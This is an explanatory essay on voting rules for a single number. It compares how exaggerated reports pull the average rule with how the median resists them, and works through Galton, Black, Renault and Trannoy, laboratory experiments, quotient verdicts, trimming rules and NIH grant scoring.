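# Voting on a number: how extreme reports pull averages and medians, and how to choose a rule that resists them

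## The problem: a group votes on a number

Groups often have to agree on one number, as when a council sets a budget, a parliament sets a tax rate, judges score a performance or an office chooses its room temperature. One way is to have each member write down a figure and combine the figures with a formula. Members who know the formula can choose their figures strategically, and some formulas reward this far more than others. Social choice theory, the branch of economics and political theory that studies collective decisions, treats such formulas as voting rules. Anyone choosing a rule needs to know how far a member can move the result by writing down a number other than the one they want.

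### One example and its vocabulary

Suppose three council members, Ada, Ben and Cleo, must agree on a figure between 0 and 100. Ada thinks 30 is right, Ben 40 and Cleo 50. A voter's *peak* is the outcome they like best. Their *report* is the figure they submit, which may differ from their peak.

Under the *average rule*, the outcome is the arithmetic mean of the reports. If all three report their peaks, the outcome is 120/3 = 40. Ada's peak is 30, and she can get it by reporting 0 while the others stay honest, which makes the outcome 90/3 = 30. Each report counts for a third, so lowering hers by 30 points lowers the outcome by 10. Cleo could likewise raise the outcome to her own peak by reporting 80 while the others stay honest. Reporting a figure more extreme than one's peak to move the outcome is called *exaggeration*.

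Under the *median rule*, the outcome is the middle report when the reports are sorted. Honest reports again give 40. If Ada reports 0, the reports are 0, 40 and 50, so the outcome is still 40.

| Reports (Ada, Ben, Cleo) | Average rule | Median rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50 (all honest) | 40 | 40 |
| 0, 40, 50 (Ada exaggerates) | 30 | 40 |
| 30, 40, 80 (Cleo exaggerates) | 50 | 40 |

Ada can move the median only by reporting more than 40, which takes it further from her peak. (With an even number of voters there are two middle reports, and the rule has to specify in advance what happens then.)

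All of this assumes that voters have *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that each voter likes outcomes less the further they lie from her peak on the same side. Ada, whose peak is 30, must prefer 40 to 50 and 20 to 10. The definition leaves open how she compares outcomes on opposite sides of her peak. She might prefer 5 to 40, for example, if she strongly dislikes overspending. Some people's preferences are not single-peaked. A parent might most want a well-funded state school but prefer a tiny school budget to a mediocre one, because the lower taxes would help them pay for a private school.

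A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. One counterexample is enough to show that a rule is not strategy-proof, and Ada's report of 0 is one for the average rule. The same false report doesn't help her under the median, but a different lie or a different set of peaks might work, so proving that the median is strategy-proof requires covering every case.

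An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of reports from which no voter gains by changing only their own. Under the average rule, the honest reports are not an equilibrium, because Ada gains by switching to 0. Her switch moves the outcome to 30, which gives Cleo more reason than before to report high, and working out where this ends takes some calculation. Under the median rule, the honest reports are an equilibrium. The outcome is already at Ben's peak, and Ada and Cleo can move it only away from their own peaks.

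An equilibrium can have an outcome that every voter dislikes. Suppose all three, through some misunderstanding, report 70 under the median rule. The outcome is 70, which all of them think much too high, yet nobody can change it alone, since two reports of 70 always remain. If Ada and Ben both reported 40 instead, the outcome would be 40, which is Ben's peak and better for Ada than 70. A *strong equilibrium* is a set of reports from which no group of voters can all gain by changing theirs together. The honest reports form a strong equilibrium, unlike the three 70s. To bring the median below 40, at least two voters must report less than 40, so Ada would need Ben or Cleo as a partner, and either of them would lose by it. For the same reason, Cleo cannot find a partner to help her raise the median above 40.

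The last term is the *fixed vote*, a ballot that the rule itself contains and that counts alongside the real ones. It is known in the literature as a "phantom voter". Adding two fixed votes at 0 to the honest reports of 30, 40 and 50 gives a median of 30. If the two fixed votes are at 100 instead, the median is 50. If they are at 20 and 35, it is 35, which is nobody's peak. Fixed votes can therefore pull the median in a chosen direction. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that they yield essentially all the strategy-proof rules that treat voters alike.

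### Galton's complaint about cranks

The case for the median as a voting rule goes back at least to the statistician Francis Galton, who published three short pieces on the subject in *Nature* in February and March 1907. The first, "One Vote, One Value", dealt with juries that assess damages and councils or committees that vote funds. Galton held that each member should have the same authority, and that an average doesn't ensure this because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Karl Pearson, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, 1924, in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*).

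In a group of n voters, a member who changes their report by some amount moves the average by that amount divided by n, however extreme the report already is. If ten of eleven councillors think a grant should be £100 and write that figure, but the eleventh writes £1,000, the average is about £182, which the ten consider far too high, while the median is £100.

In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) argued for the median on the grounds that any other figure has a majority of the voters against it as too low or too high. In the council of three, Ada and Ben both find 45 too high, and Ben and Cleo both find 35 too low. Only 40 has no majority against it. In the letter headed *The Ballot-Box*, published on 28 March, Galton (1907) proposed that juries setting damages and councils granting money should make the median their declared rule. Galton added that striking out any one figure shifts the median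 by only half a place in the ranking, whereas in a small group it may shift the mean a great deal. Removing the £1,000 from the eleven councillors' figures lowers the average from £182 to £100 but does not change the median.

In Galton's data, however, the average did better than the median. Visitors to a fat stock exhibition in Plymouth had paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. From 787 usable guesses, Galton reported a median of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrects both figures from the worksheets, giving a median of 1,208 lb and a true weight of 1,197 lb. The mean of the guesses was also 1,197 lb, while the median was 11 lb too high. Leaving out equal numbers of the highest and lowest guesses before averaging would have made the answer worse, since it moves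 the result from 1,197 lb towards 1,208 lb.

That is one contest, and its main difference from a council vote is people's incentives. The prizes went to the closest guesses, so everyone had a reason to write down what they really believed, and nobody cared whether the combined figure came out high or low. Galton remarked that the fee deterred practical joking and that passion and oratory didn't influence the guesses. When reports are honest and there is a true answer, the median can be less accurate because it ignores the size of people's disagreements, and in Plymouth it was, by about one per cent. A councillor who wants a bigger grant has a stake in where the number lands, and there is no true answer to be close to. The ox contest therefore doesn't test how well either rule works when people want to push the result up or down.

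Galton also suggested a way to find the median without collecting figures, in an 1899 paper that Pearson describes in *Statistical Investigations*. The chair names two sums, A and a larger one B, and takes three shows of hands: for less than A, for something between, and for more than B. If opinions follow a bell curve, the shares of hands are enough to locate the median. Suppose A is £100 and B is £200, and of 100 members 40 want less than £100 and 20 want more than £200. On a bell curve the 40 per cent mark lies about 0.25 standard deviations below the median and the 80 per cent mark about 0.84 above it. The median is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.84), or about 23 per cent, of the way from £100 to £200, which is about £123.

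Members don't name a figure under this method, so they can't name an absurd one. But the method only estimates the median, and an estimate doesn't necessarily resist exaggeration as the median does. Members can again gain by exaggerating. One who would like £150 but raises a hand for "more than £200" lifts the estimate to about £124. If the actual median is below £150, the same lie would have left it unchanged.

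### Black's result on the middle peak

Galton observed that a majority finds every figure other than the median too high or too low. This is nearly a theorem about voting, but it doesn't establish that people who find a figure too high will vote against it. The Scottish economist Duncan Black supplied that step in 1948, in a paper on how committees decide. He imagined a committee that votes on proposals two at a time, and looked for the one, if any, that beats all the others by a simple majority. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, sum up the "celebrated result" that when preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's favourite outcome beats any alternative.

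Vlek (2009) explains the reason in *Duncan Black*. In a vote between 40 and 35, Ben votes for 40 because it is his peak, and Cleo does too because 35 is further below her peak of 50. In a vote between 40 and 45, Ben and Ada vote for 40. For any odd number n of voters, there are (n − 1)/2 voters on each side of the middle peak. Against a lower number, the middle voter and everyone above vote for the middle peak, giving it (n + 1)/2 votes, a majority. Against a higher number, the middle voter and everyone below vote for it. If n is even, the two middle peaks can tie with each other, and the chair has to decide.

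Because Cleo's preferences are single-peaked, she must prefer 40 to 35, as both are below her peak of 50 and 40 is closer to it. Her vote depends on nothing else about her feelings, so the result doesn't depend on how strongly anyone cares. If Cleo's peak were 95, the middle peak would still be 40, while the average of the three peaks would rise to 55. Whether that is a virtue depends on whether a strong wish ought to count for more than a mild one, which is not a mathematical question. Black expected single-peaked preferences in "some important practical problems", and Vlek's examples are numerical, such as the legal school-leaving age. Caplin and Nalebuff point out that the result fails once the options differ in more than one respect.

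Black assumed that members vote sincerely. In this procedure they have little reason not to, because, as Vlek notes, the theorem implies that no voter or group of voters can get an outcome they like better by voting differently. Anyone who prefers 45 to the middle peak of 40 is in a minority, and the majority still chooses 40 over 45 however that minority votes. But Black's committee votes on pairs of proposals instead of submitting numbers, so the median rule for reports needs its own proof.

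### Why numbers are easier than candidates

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, every rule that picks a single winner from their rankings without using chance either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a false ballot. The theorem doesn't apply to the median rule when voters are single-peaked, because they can't rank the options in any order. Three figures, 30, 40 and 50, have six possible rankings, and single-peakedness excludes the two that put 40 last. If voters may hold even one of those two, the median is no longer strategy-proof. Suppose Ada likes 30 best, then 50, then 40, and the other two voters report 40 and 50. If she reports 30, the median is 40, her worst outcome. If she reports 50, the median is 50, so she gains by lying. Single-peakedness makes a strategy-proof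 rule possible but doesn't make every rule strategy-proof, and the average still sometimes rewards false reports.

### An order of work for choosing a rule

Every remedy for extreme reports has drawbacks, so it helps to know first how far members could push an average. A group can estimate this from the likely peaks, the number of voters, and the lowest and highest figures anyone may report. If the result is tolerable, the average has the advantage of using everything people report. If it isn't, the group can limit what voters may report, drop the most extreme reports before averaging, or use the median, with or without fixed votes. Before adopting a remedy, the group can check the conditions it needs, which may include single-peaked preferences, voters who act alone rather than in blocs that can agree on their reports, and only one number to set. The last condition holds when a council votes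 on the size of its budget, but not when it votes on how to divide the budget among schools, roads and parks.

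## Predict how far an average will be pulled

We can work out where Ada's and Cleo's exaggeration ends by first finding what one voter does when she knows the other voters' reports, and then finding the equilibrium.

### One voter's best reply

A voter who wants the average of n reports to equal her peak needs them to add up to n times her peak, and the other voters have already supplied part of that sum. Her best reply is therefore

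n × her peak − the sum of the other reports,

cut off at the ends of the scale. If the result is below the bottom of the scale she reports the bottom, and if it is above the top she reports the top. She then misses her peak, but she gets as close to it as she can.

If the other two report honestly, Ada's best reply is 3 × 30 − 90 = 0, Ben's is 3 × 40 − 80 = 40, which is his honest figure, and Cleo's is 3 × 50 − 70 = 80. Suppose they continue in rounds, each giving the best reply to the others' latest reports.

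| Round | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| First replies | 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Second replies | 0 | 40 | 100 | 46.7 |
| Third replies | 0 | 20 | 100 | 40 |

After the third round, nobody can gain by changing their report. Ada would go lower and Cleo higher, but they are already at the ends of the scale. The average already equals Ben's preferred number, but only because he reports half of it.

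### The outcome when everyone exaggerates

The same pattern appears in every group. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that the average rule always has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium gives the same outcome. Everyone whose peak lies below that outcome reports the bottom of the scale, and everyone whose peak lies above it reports the top. This is because a voter who finds the outcome too high and has reported anything above the bottom would do better by reporting a lower number, so the reports are not yet in equilibrium. Only a voter whose peak is exactly the outcome has no reason to move from a number in between, and if all the peaks differ there is at most one such voter.

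A group cannot gain by acting together either. Everyone who wants a lower outcome is already at the bottom, everyone who wants a higher one is already at the top, and any change that helps one camp hurts the other. This is therefore a strong equilibrium. The three reports of 70 that trap the council under the median rule would not trap it under the average rule, because any one of the three members could lower the figure alone.

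On a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome is the median of 2n − 1 numbers, which are the n peaks and the n − 1 evenly spaced points 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. For peaks of .30, .40 and .50, the added points are .33 and .67. The five numbers in order are .30, .33, .40, .50 and .67, so the outcome is .40.

Suppose five voters have peaks of .05, .15, .25, .65 and .85. The predicted average is the median of those peaks and the points .2, .4, .6 and .8. That median is .4, which is nobody's peak. The three voters below .4 report 0 and the two above it report 1, so the average of their reports is also .4. If all five had reported honestly, the average would have been .39, so exaggeration shifts the result by .01 in this group.

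The formula works because the outcome has n − 1 of the peaks and added points on each side, which makes it the middle number. Suppose first that k voters have peaks above the outcome and the rest have peaks below it. Those k voters report 1, the others report 0, and the outcome is k/n. Then n − k peaks and k − 1 added points lie below the outcome, and k peaks and n − 1 − k added points lie above it, so each side has n − 1 numbers. Now suppose one voter's peak equals the outcome and k peaks are above it. That voter's report can be anything from 0 to 1, so the outcome is between k/n and (k + 1)/n, inclusive, and the same count puts n − 1 numbers on each side. The added points behave like fixed votes, and a strategy-proof median rule that included them would give the same outcome from honest reports.

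Yamamura (2008), in *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes*, proved that the recipe works beyond the plain average, for any rule that treats voters alike, responds smoothly to reports, can produce every outcome on the scale and always rises when one report rises. The added points are the rule's results when one voter reports the top and the rest the bottom, when two voters report the top, and so on. If votes carry different weights, as shareholders' votes do, Renault and Trannoy list the voters from the highest peak down and use the running total of their weights.

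Someone who sees only the reports can't work backwards to the peaks. In *Voting over Resource Allocation*, Rollmann gives the example of three volleyball players with peaks of 25, 40 and 65 euros out of 100 for new balls. In equilibrium they report 0, 20 and 100, the same as Ada, Ben and Cleo, even though the players' honest average is 43.3 and the council's is 40.

### Large groups

In a large group the one voter who may report a middling figure hardly affects the result. Everyone else reports 0 or 1, so the average is simply the share of voters who report 1, and those are the voters with peaks above the outcome. The outcome x therefore satisfies

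x = the share of voters whose peaks lie above x.

There is only one such x, because the right-hand side falls as x rises. An organiser can find it from a survey without knowing anyone's exact peak. Suppose a club of 1,000 members sets its annual fee by averaging members' votes on a scale from £0 to £200. If 46 per cent of members want more than £80, the outcome will be above £80, because £80 is 40 per cent of the way up the scale. If 41 per cent want more than £90, which is 45 per cent of the way up, the outcome will be below £90.

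The equation also gives the direction of the pull. Suppose the median peak is .3. Half the voters want more than .3, and that share, .5, is greater than .3, so x must be higher than .3. At .5, at most half the voters want more, so x can't be higher than .5. In general, the outcome lies between the median peak and the middle of the scale, even if no one wants the middle. Whoever sets the ends of the scale therefore influences the result.

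### How much harm this does

One way to measure the harm is the gap between the equilibrium outcome and the honest average. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, found limits on that gap, and they follow from the large-group equation. If the outcome is x, a share x of the voters have peaks above x and the rest have peaks at or below it. The mean peak is lowest when the first lot are only just above x and the others are all at 0, which gives x × x. It is highest when the first lot are all at 1 and the others are all at x, which gives x + (1 − x)x, or 2x − x². The mean peak m must lie between these two values, and solving for x gives

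1 − √(1 − m) ≤ x ≤ √m.

If the mean peak is 1/2, the outcome lies between .29 and .71, within about .2 of the honest average. Renault and Trannoy worked out the corresponding limits for the median.

| Mean peak | Outcome under the average rule, everyone exaggerating | Outcome under the median rule, everyone honest |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | .05 to .32 | 0 to .20 |
| .25 | .13 to .50 | 0 to .50 |
| .50 | .29 to .71 | 0 to 1 |
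| .75 | .50 to .87 | .50 to 1 |

When the honest average is between 1/4 and 3/4, the manipulated average stays within a narrower band around it than the median does. The comparison is less clear when the honest average is closer to 0 or 1. If it is about .10, the manipulated average can be more than three times as high. This happens when about 32 per cent of voters want .32 and the rest want 0. The larger group can't report less than 0, but the smaller group can report 1 instead of .32, which raises the average to about .32.

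Renault and Trannoy put the largest possible gap between the honest average and the outcome at .21, for a mean of 1/2, which is too low by their own limits. If half the voters have peaks at 0 and half at .5, the honest average is .25. The upper half all report 1, so the outcome is .5 and the gap is .25. This is the largest gap possible for any mean.

These distributions were chosen to make the gap as large as possible. When peaks are symmetric about the middle of the scale, exaggeration cancels out and the gap is zero. Budget votes often have many low peaks and fewer high ones. If the number of peaks falls at a steady rate to none at 1, the honest average is .33, the average with everyone exaggerating is .38 and the median is .29, so the exaggerated average and the median miss the honest average by similar amounts in opposite directions. The average can also miss by more than the median.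 With 60 per cent of peaks spread evenly between 0 and .4 and the other 40 per cent all at .4, Renault and Trannoy get .4 from the average and .33 from the median, against an honest average of .28.

The limits are fractions of the scale, so their importance depends on what the scale covers. A gap of .2 is two points on a ten-point score. It is £200,000 when members may name any amount from £0 to £1 million, even if every serious proposal was between £50,000 and £150,000.

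Galton's complaint that averaging gives cranks too much influence holds when people report honestly. But in equilibrium, if the outcome is .5, a voter who wants .51 and a voter who wants 1 both report 1. Voters with moderate preferences gain most from exaggerating because they have the most room between what they want and the end of the scale, while a voter who wants 1 can't report anything higher.

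### The case for keeping the average

Suppose a town must divide a school budget between two kinds of school. Sixty per cent of residents want all of it to go to the first kind, and 40 per cent want all of it to go to the second. The median rule gives the first kind the whole budget, while the average gives it 60 per cent. Nobody can exaggerate, because every resident's preferred split is at an end of the scale, so 60 per cent is both the average of honest votes and the equilibrium. Renault and Trannoy use a similar example, with Arabic and Hebrew schools, and argue that the median's result is hard to call fair when both communities pay the taxes.

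In several tax systems, the way each taxpayer divides the tax acts as a report, weighted by the amount paid. In Ontario and Saskatchewan, households can direct their property taxes to the public school board or to a separate Catholic one. French firms can choose which colleges and programmes receive their training tax, which raised about €2 billion in 2011. Renault and Trannoy observe that these firms, especially small ones, typically fund a single institution although they are allowed to fund several. Their theory predicts this, but a firm that likes one college, or doesn't want the trouble of choosing two, would do the same.

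The average protects only some minorities. It moves the outcome from the median peak towards the middle of the scale, which helps a minority on the opposite side of the middle from the majority and hurts one that is on the same side but further out. Five voters with peaks of .55, .60, .65, .70 and .95 get .65 from the median and .60 from the average, which is worse for the voter at .95. Renault and Trannoy show that a minority that wants more than the majority gains from switching from the median to the average if its share of the votes is larger than the median outcome and smaller than its own median peak. The school example meets this sufficient condition. On a scale that measures the share for the second kind of school, the minority has .4 of the votes, the median outcome is 0 and the minority's median peak is 1.

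### What it costs honest voters

Under the average rule, unlike the median rule, a voter needs to know the sum of the others' reports to work out her best report. In a large group she needs to know only whether the outcome will be above or below her peak, which is easy to predict if her peak is extreme and hard if it is near the middle. The equilibrium calculations assume that everyone knows everyone's peak. Renault and Trannoy report that in large groups the outcome is the same when voters don't have this information, but that may not hold for a committee of seven.

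A voter who reports honestly, whether on principle or because she hasn't noticed the incentive to exaggerate, loses influence to voters who exaggerate. With the same five voters, whose peaks are .05, .15, .25, .65 and .85, the average is .39 if everyone is honest and .4 if everyone exaggerates. If only the two high voters exaggerate, by reporting 1, it is .49. If only the three low voters do, by reporting 0, it is .30. One-sided exaggeration therefore moves the average by .09 or .10 here, while universal exaggeration moves it by .01.

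A chair who appeals for honesty may therefore make things worse if only one side listens. If honest voters are about equally common in every camp, the result is milder. In a large group where a share h of voters at each peak are honest, the outcome x solves x = h × the mean peak + (1 − h) × the share of voters with peaks above x. It always lies between the honest average and the full equilibrium.

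### What people do in the laboratory

*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) reports the first experiment on this rule. Participants voted on the quantity of a public good, which everyone in the group shares, and the average of their votes set the quantity. The experimenters assigned each participant a preference, so they could compare votes with true peaks. In Renault and Trannoy's summary, participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences, and the outcome fell between the honest average and the equilibrium. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) cites the same study as consistent with its own finding that people vote for the extremes when the best strategy is easy to spot. The two readings are compatible if some participants exaggerated and others didn't,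 but neither shows how many did.

*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) is the better source for numbers. Its experiment involved 168 students in Milan, in eight sessions of 21 people. Each student received a position from 0 to 20 and chose a number in the same range. The outcome was the average of the 21 choices, and students could earn more the closer it was to their position. Everyone played 25 rounds. Half the students knew that each position belonged to exactly one person, and the other half knew only that positions were random.

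When positions were known, students exaggerated fully in 44.4 per cent of choices, choosing 0 if their position was below 10 or 20 if it was above. Only 8.9 per cent of choices were exactly honest. These shares leave out students at 0, 10 and 20, whose honest and strategic choices coincide. Results in the other half of the experiment were similar. Students exaggerated more once they had some experience and could see the outcome of the previous round.

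Nearly half the choices were neither fully honest nor fully exaggerated, so the equilibrium predicts the direction in which people shift their reports better than the numbers they report. Students near the ends of the line exaggerated fully 58 per cent of the time, and those nearest the centre 23 per cent, even though students near the centre had more to gain. If everyone else is honest, a student at 9 who reports 0 moves the outcome by 9/21, or .43, in her favour, while a student at 1 who reports 0 moves it by only .05. Students near the ends may have felt that a small exaggeration was less of a lie, or students near the centre may have been less sure which way to exaggerate.

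The sample probably overstates how readily people exaggerate, because most of the students were studying economics and 38 per cent had taken a course in game theory. With one student at every position, the honest average and the equilibrium outcome are both 10, so the experiment also can't show much about how far exaggeration pulls an average.

### When voters know different things

So far voters have disagreed only about what they want, but on many committees they also know different things. One member has looked into the costs of a project, another into its risks, and the group averages their ratings to pool what they found. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015) modelled this case in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*. Each member sees one piece of the truth, and all agree that the decision should follow the average of the pieces. But each wants the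 decision to be higher or lower than that average by a fixed, known amount, called her bias.

In Rausser and colleagues' model, a member's best report is what she found plus a shift with two parts. The first, which they call exaggeration, is n times her bias, because her report counts for only one nth of the average. The second, counter-exaggeration, offsets the amount by which she expects the others to distort their reports.

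Suppose one member is biased by +5 and another by −5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The first begins by adding 10 to what she found, and the second by subtracting 10. Each then has to cancel the other's 10, so their shifts grow to 20, then 30, and so on. No pair of shifts can satisfy both members, because the first wants the shifts to add up to 10 and the second wants them to add up to −10. Rausser and colleagues prove that only a limit on reports can stop this escalation, and that a limit at one end is enough.

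Exaggeration can grow far beyond the change each member wanted. Suppose each finding is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and reports must stay within that range. The formula then gives shifts of about +45 and −45, although each member wanted to move the result by only 5. The first member reports 100 whenever her finding is above 55, so nearly half the time others can learn from her report only that her finding was above 55. If both find that the project deserves 90, they report 100 and 45, and the average is about 73, which is lower than even the 85 that the member with the negative bias wanted. Both members are worse off because exaggeration destroys information.

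Members who hit the limits most often lose the most. When the limits are symmetric, those are the members with the strongest biases. If the scale has a floor but no effective ceiling, the member with the strongest upward bias does best.

### Why courts reject quotient verdicts

Juries that set damages face the same problem, and some have used an average. In a quotient verdict, the jurors agree in advance to be bound by the average of the figures they each write down. American courts generally treat such verdicts as improper. In *McDonald v. Pless* (1915), two lawyers sued a client for $4,000 in fees and the jury awarded $2,916. The client alleged that the jurors had reached this sum by averaging their twelve figures, as they had agreed beforehand. The Supreme Court said that if this had happened, the method was arbitrary and unjust.

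The main objection is that jurors promise to accept the average before they have seen it. A juror should agree to a verdict because she has weighed the evidence and thinks the sum is right. The promise also lets one juror pull the average by naming an extreme sum, the power Galton complained of, when the others have already given up the right to object.

Courts generally allow jurors to average their figures as a starting point, provided that they then discuss the result and each is free to reject it. That freedom removes much of the incentive to exaggerate, because jurors can reject an average that one extreme figure has distorted. The objection to jurors promising in advance to accept the average would apply equally if they promised to accept the median.

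The rule is hard to enforce. In *McDonald v. Pless* the Court let the award stand because the only evidence of the agreement was a juror's testimony, and the Court would not allow jurors to undermine their own verdict by describing how they reached it. The Federal Rules of Evidence still bar most such testimony.

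## Limit what voters may report

The average rule needs some limit on reports. Ada wants the three reports to add up to 90, Ben wants 120 and Cleo wants 150. If members may write any figure, including negative ones, each can bring the sum to their own target, whatever the other two write. The sum can match only one target, so somebody always gains by changing their report, and there is no equilibrium. The same happens in any group where two members have different peaks.

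A floor alone is enough to produce an equilibrium, as in Rausser and colleagues' model, but the voter with the highest peak gets exactly the average she wants. Suppose five voters have peaks of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85, and they may report any figure from 0 upwards. The voter who wants 85 reports 425, the others report 0, and the average is 85. The other four want a lower average but can't report less than 0. In a group of a thousand, she could get the same result by reporting 85,000.

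### The ends of the scale

Most groups set both ends. If reports must lie between a bottom L and a top U, and everyone exaggerates, the outcome is the median of the n peaks and the n − 1 points

L + k(U − L)/n, for k = 1, 2, ..., n − 1.

This is the formula from the previous section, stretched to fit the scale. If every peak lies above the top of the scale, the outcome is the top, and if every peak lies below the bottom, the outcome is the bottom. With the bottom at 0, changing the top gives the same five voters very different results.

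| Top of the scale | Added points | Reports in equilibrium | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0, 0, 25, 50, 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 18, 36, 54, 72 | 0, 0, 0, 90, 90 | 36 |
| 100 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 40 |
| 200 | 40, 80, 120, 160 | 0, 0, 0, 125, 200 | 65 |
| 500 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 425 | 85 |

Raising the highest allowed report from 100 to 200 lifts the outcome from 40 to 65, even though nobody in this group wants more than 85. The limit has this effect only because people exaggerate. If all five were honest, the average would be 39 for any limit of 85 or more.

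Voters do seem to exaggerate enough for the limits of the scale to matter. In *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (2019), Louis, Núñez and Xefteris had groups of five students choose a number from 1 to 100, with everyone's preferred number known to the group. Under the plain average, the outcome was on average 4.6 points from the equilibrium prediction and 8.5 points from the average that honest reports would have given. The experiment used the same scale throughout, so the effect of moving the top of the scale is still a prediction, though one based on observed behaviour.

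The large-group equation changes in the same way, to x = L + (U − L) × the share of voters with peaks above x. If peaks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the bottom is 0, a top of 50 gives an outcome of about 33, a top of 100 gives 50 and a top of 200 gives about 67. A higher top never lowers the outcome, so voters with high peaks should want a high top and voters with low peaks a low one. If the group votes on the scale first, the same contest just happens earlier. It is safer to fix the ends before anyone knows the proposals, using something no voter controls, such as the range of the last ten years' figures. Exaggeration pulls the outcome towards the middle of the scale, so whoever sets the ends should ask whether that middle would be an acceptable result.

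A narrow scale limits how far extreme reports can move the result, but it also rules out some outcomes. If every member of a council wants 95 and the top of the scale is 90, the council gets 90. Renault and Trannoy consider this the ethical drawback of any cap, but still see a use for caps and floors in protecting minorities without giving them too much. Italian taxpayers, for example, may direct up to 0.8 per cent of their income tax to a church, even if the most devout would give more.

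A floor on reports can help a minority that the average rule would otherwise hurt, like the voter at .95 in the previous section. On a scale from 0 to 100, the five peaks there are 55, 60, 65, 70 and 95, and the average gives 60 where the median gives 65. With a floor of 50, the two lowest voters have to report 50 instead of 0. The voter at 65 then finds the outcome too high and drops from 100 to 50, and the average becomes 70. Any floor above about 42 would raise the average above the median's 65. Under the median rule, a floor has no effect until it passes 65. Renault and Trannoy prove that whenever the minority's share of the votes is no larger than the median outcome, the floor needed to help the minority is lower under the average than under the median.

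Limits on reports don't reduce the incentive to exaggerate within them. A voter whose preferred outcome is above the upper limit can't report it, but she loses less than it seems, because the moderates on her side also report the limit. She does lose any chance of an outcome above it.

### Pulling in the outliers

A fixed scale has to be wide enough for every figure the group might reasonably choose, which leaves a lot of room for exaggeration. The group can instead set the limit after seeing the reports. Winsorising does this by replacing each outlying report with the nearest permitted figure before averaging, whereas a trimmed mean drops outlying reports altogether. In the council where ten members write £100 and the eleventh writes £1,000, a rule that pulls every report to within £50 of the median counts the £1,000 as £150, and the average falls from about £182 to £105.

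The effect on incentives depends on how the rule sets the limit. Suppose it replaces the highest report with the second highest and the lowest with the second lowest. With peaks of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85, honest reports count as 15, 15, 25, 65 and 65, and the average is 37. The voter at 85 gains nothing by reporting a higher number. But if the voter at 65 reports 85, her report counts twice and raises the outcome by 8, instead of by 4 as under a plain average.

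A limit of 20 either side of the median report has a different weakness, because the middle voter can move the limits by changing her own report. Honest reports count as 5, 15, 25, 45 and 45, which average 27. If the middle voter lowers her report by 1, the two high reports each count as 1 less. She can bring the outcome to her peak of 25 by reporting about 21.7, a much smaller lie than she would need under the plain average.

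This second version does reach a stable outcome if everyone exaggerates. The two low voters end up 20 below the middle report and the two high voters 20 above it, so they cancel out. The outcome is then whatever the middle voter reports, and she has no reason to report anything but her peak. The result is 25, the same as under the median rule. The outcome also matches the median in any other odd-sized group, as long as the limits stay inside the scale. So the width of the limit makes no difference once everyone exaggerates, but it can when some or all of the voters are honest. The sincere voter at 85 counts as 45, the same as the voter at 65, so the rule ignores the difference between them.

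### Asking for a reason

A group can also leave an outlying report unchanged and ask the voter to explain it. Grant panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) do roughly this. Panel members score each application from 1 (best) to 9. A few assigned reviewers present the application, and after the discussion they state their final scores, which set a range. According to NIH's *Reviewer Guide* (July 2025), members who took no part in the discussion must give a reason if they want to score outside the range, but they may not reopen the debate. NIH's *Study Section Chair's Discussion Cheat Sheet* (2025) has the chair ask whether anyone wants to score outside the range, and why.

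This rule requires members to explain such scores but does not cap them. Members still score in private, and the agency averages all the scores and multiplies by 10, as described in NIH's *Scoring System and Procedure*. If nineteen members score an application 2 and a twentieth scores it 9, the result is 23.5, compared with 20 if all twenty score it 2. If the twentieth member had stayed within a range of 2 to 3, the result would have been at most 20.5.

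Members can still vote at the end of the range without saying anything. The assigned reviewers have more power than the rest, because one outlying score from any of them widens the range for everybody. As a separate check, the NIH official who runs the panel looks before the meeting for scores or critiques that are out of line with the others. If the reviewers don't resolve the difference, the chair makes sure the panel discusses it.

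A member with a sincere extreme view keeps the full weight of her score but has to defend it in front of colleagues. That seems fair if she has a good reason, but a confident exaggerator will find the defense easier than a shy expert will.

*NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes* (Cobb, 2026) describes an August 2026 proposal to tell applicants and NIH programme staff only whether an application fell in the top 25 per cent, the next 25 per cent, or neither. Reviewers would score as before, and NIH would still average the scores internally. An extreme score would then make no difference to most applications but a large difference to those near a boundary.

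### One small step at a time

Suppose a council votes on the same figure every year, and reports must lie within 20 of the current one. If the figure is now 60, the scale runs from 40 to 80. The voters at 5, 15 and 25 report 40, those at 65 and 85 report 80, and the outcome is 56. Next year the scale runs from 36 to 76, and the outcome is 52. The figure keeps falling until it reaches 25, and it stays there because two voters want more and two want less. In effect, each voter only pushes the figure up or down, so a series of limited averages ends up at the median peak.

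Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, apply this idea to one voter at a time. A randomly chosen voter sees the current figure and moves it to the point she likes best within a small distance, and the next voter starts from there. The permitted distance shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of voters so far. The sum of these distances has no upper limit, so the figure can move any distance over time, but each late voter moves it very little. For a single number, the figure converges to the median of voters' preferred values, where the next voter is equally likely to push it up or down.

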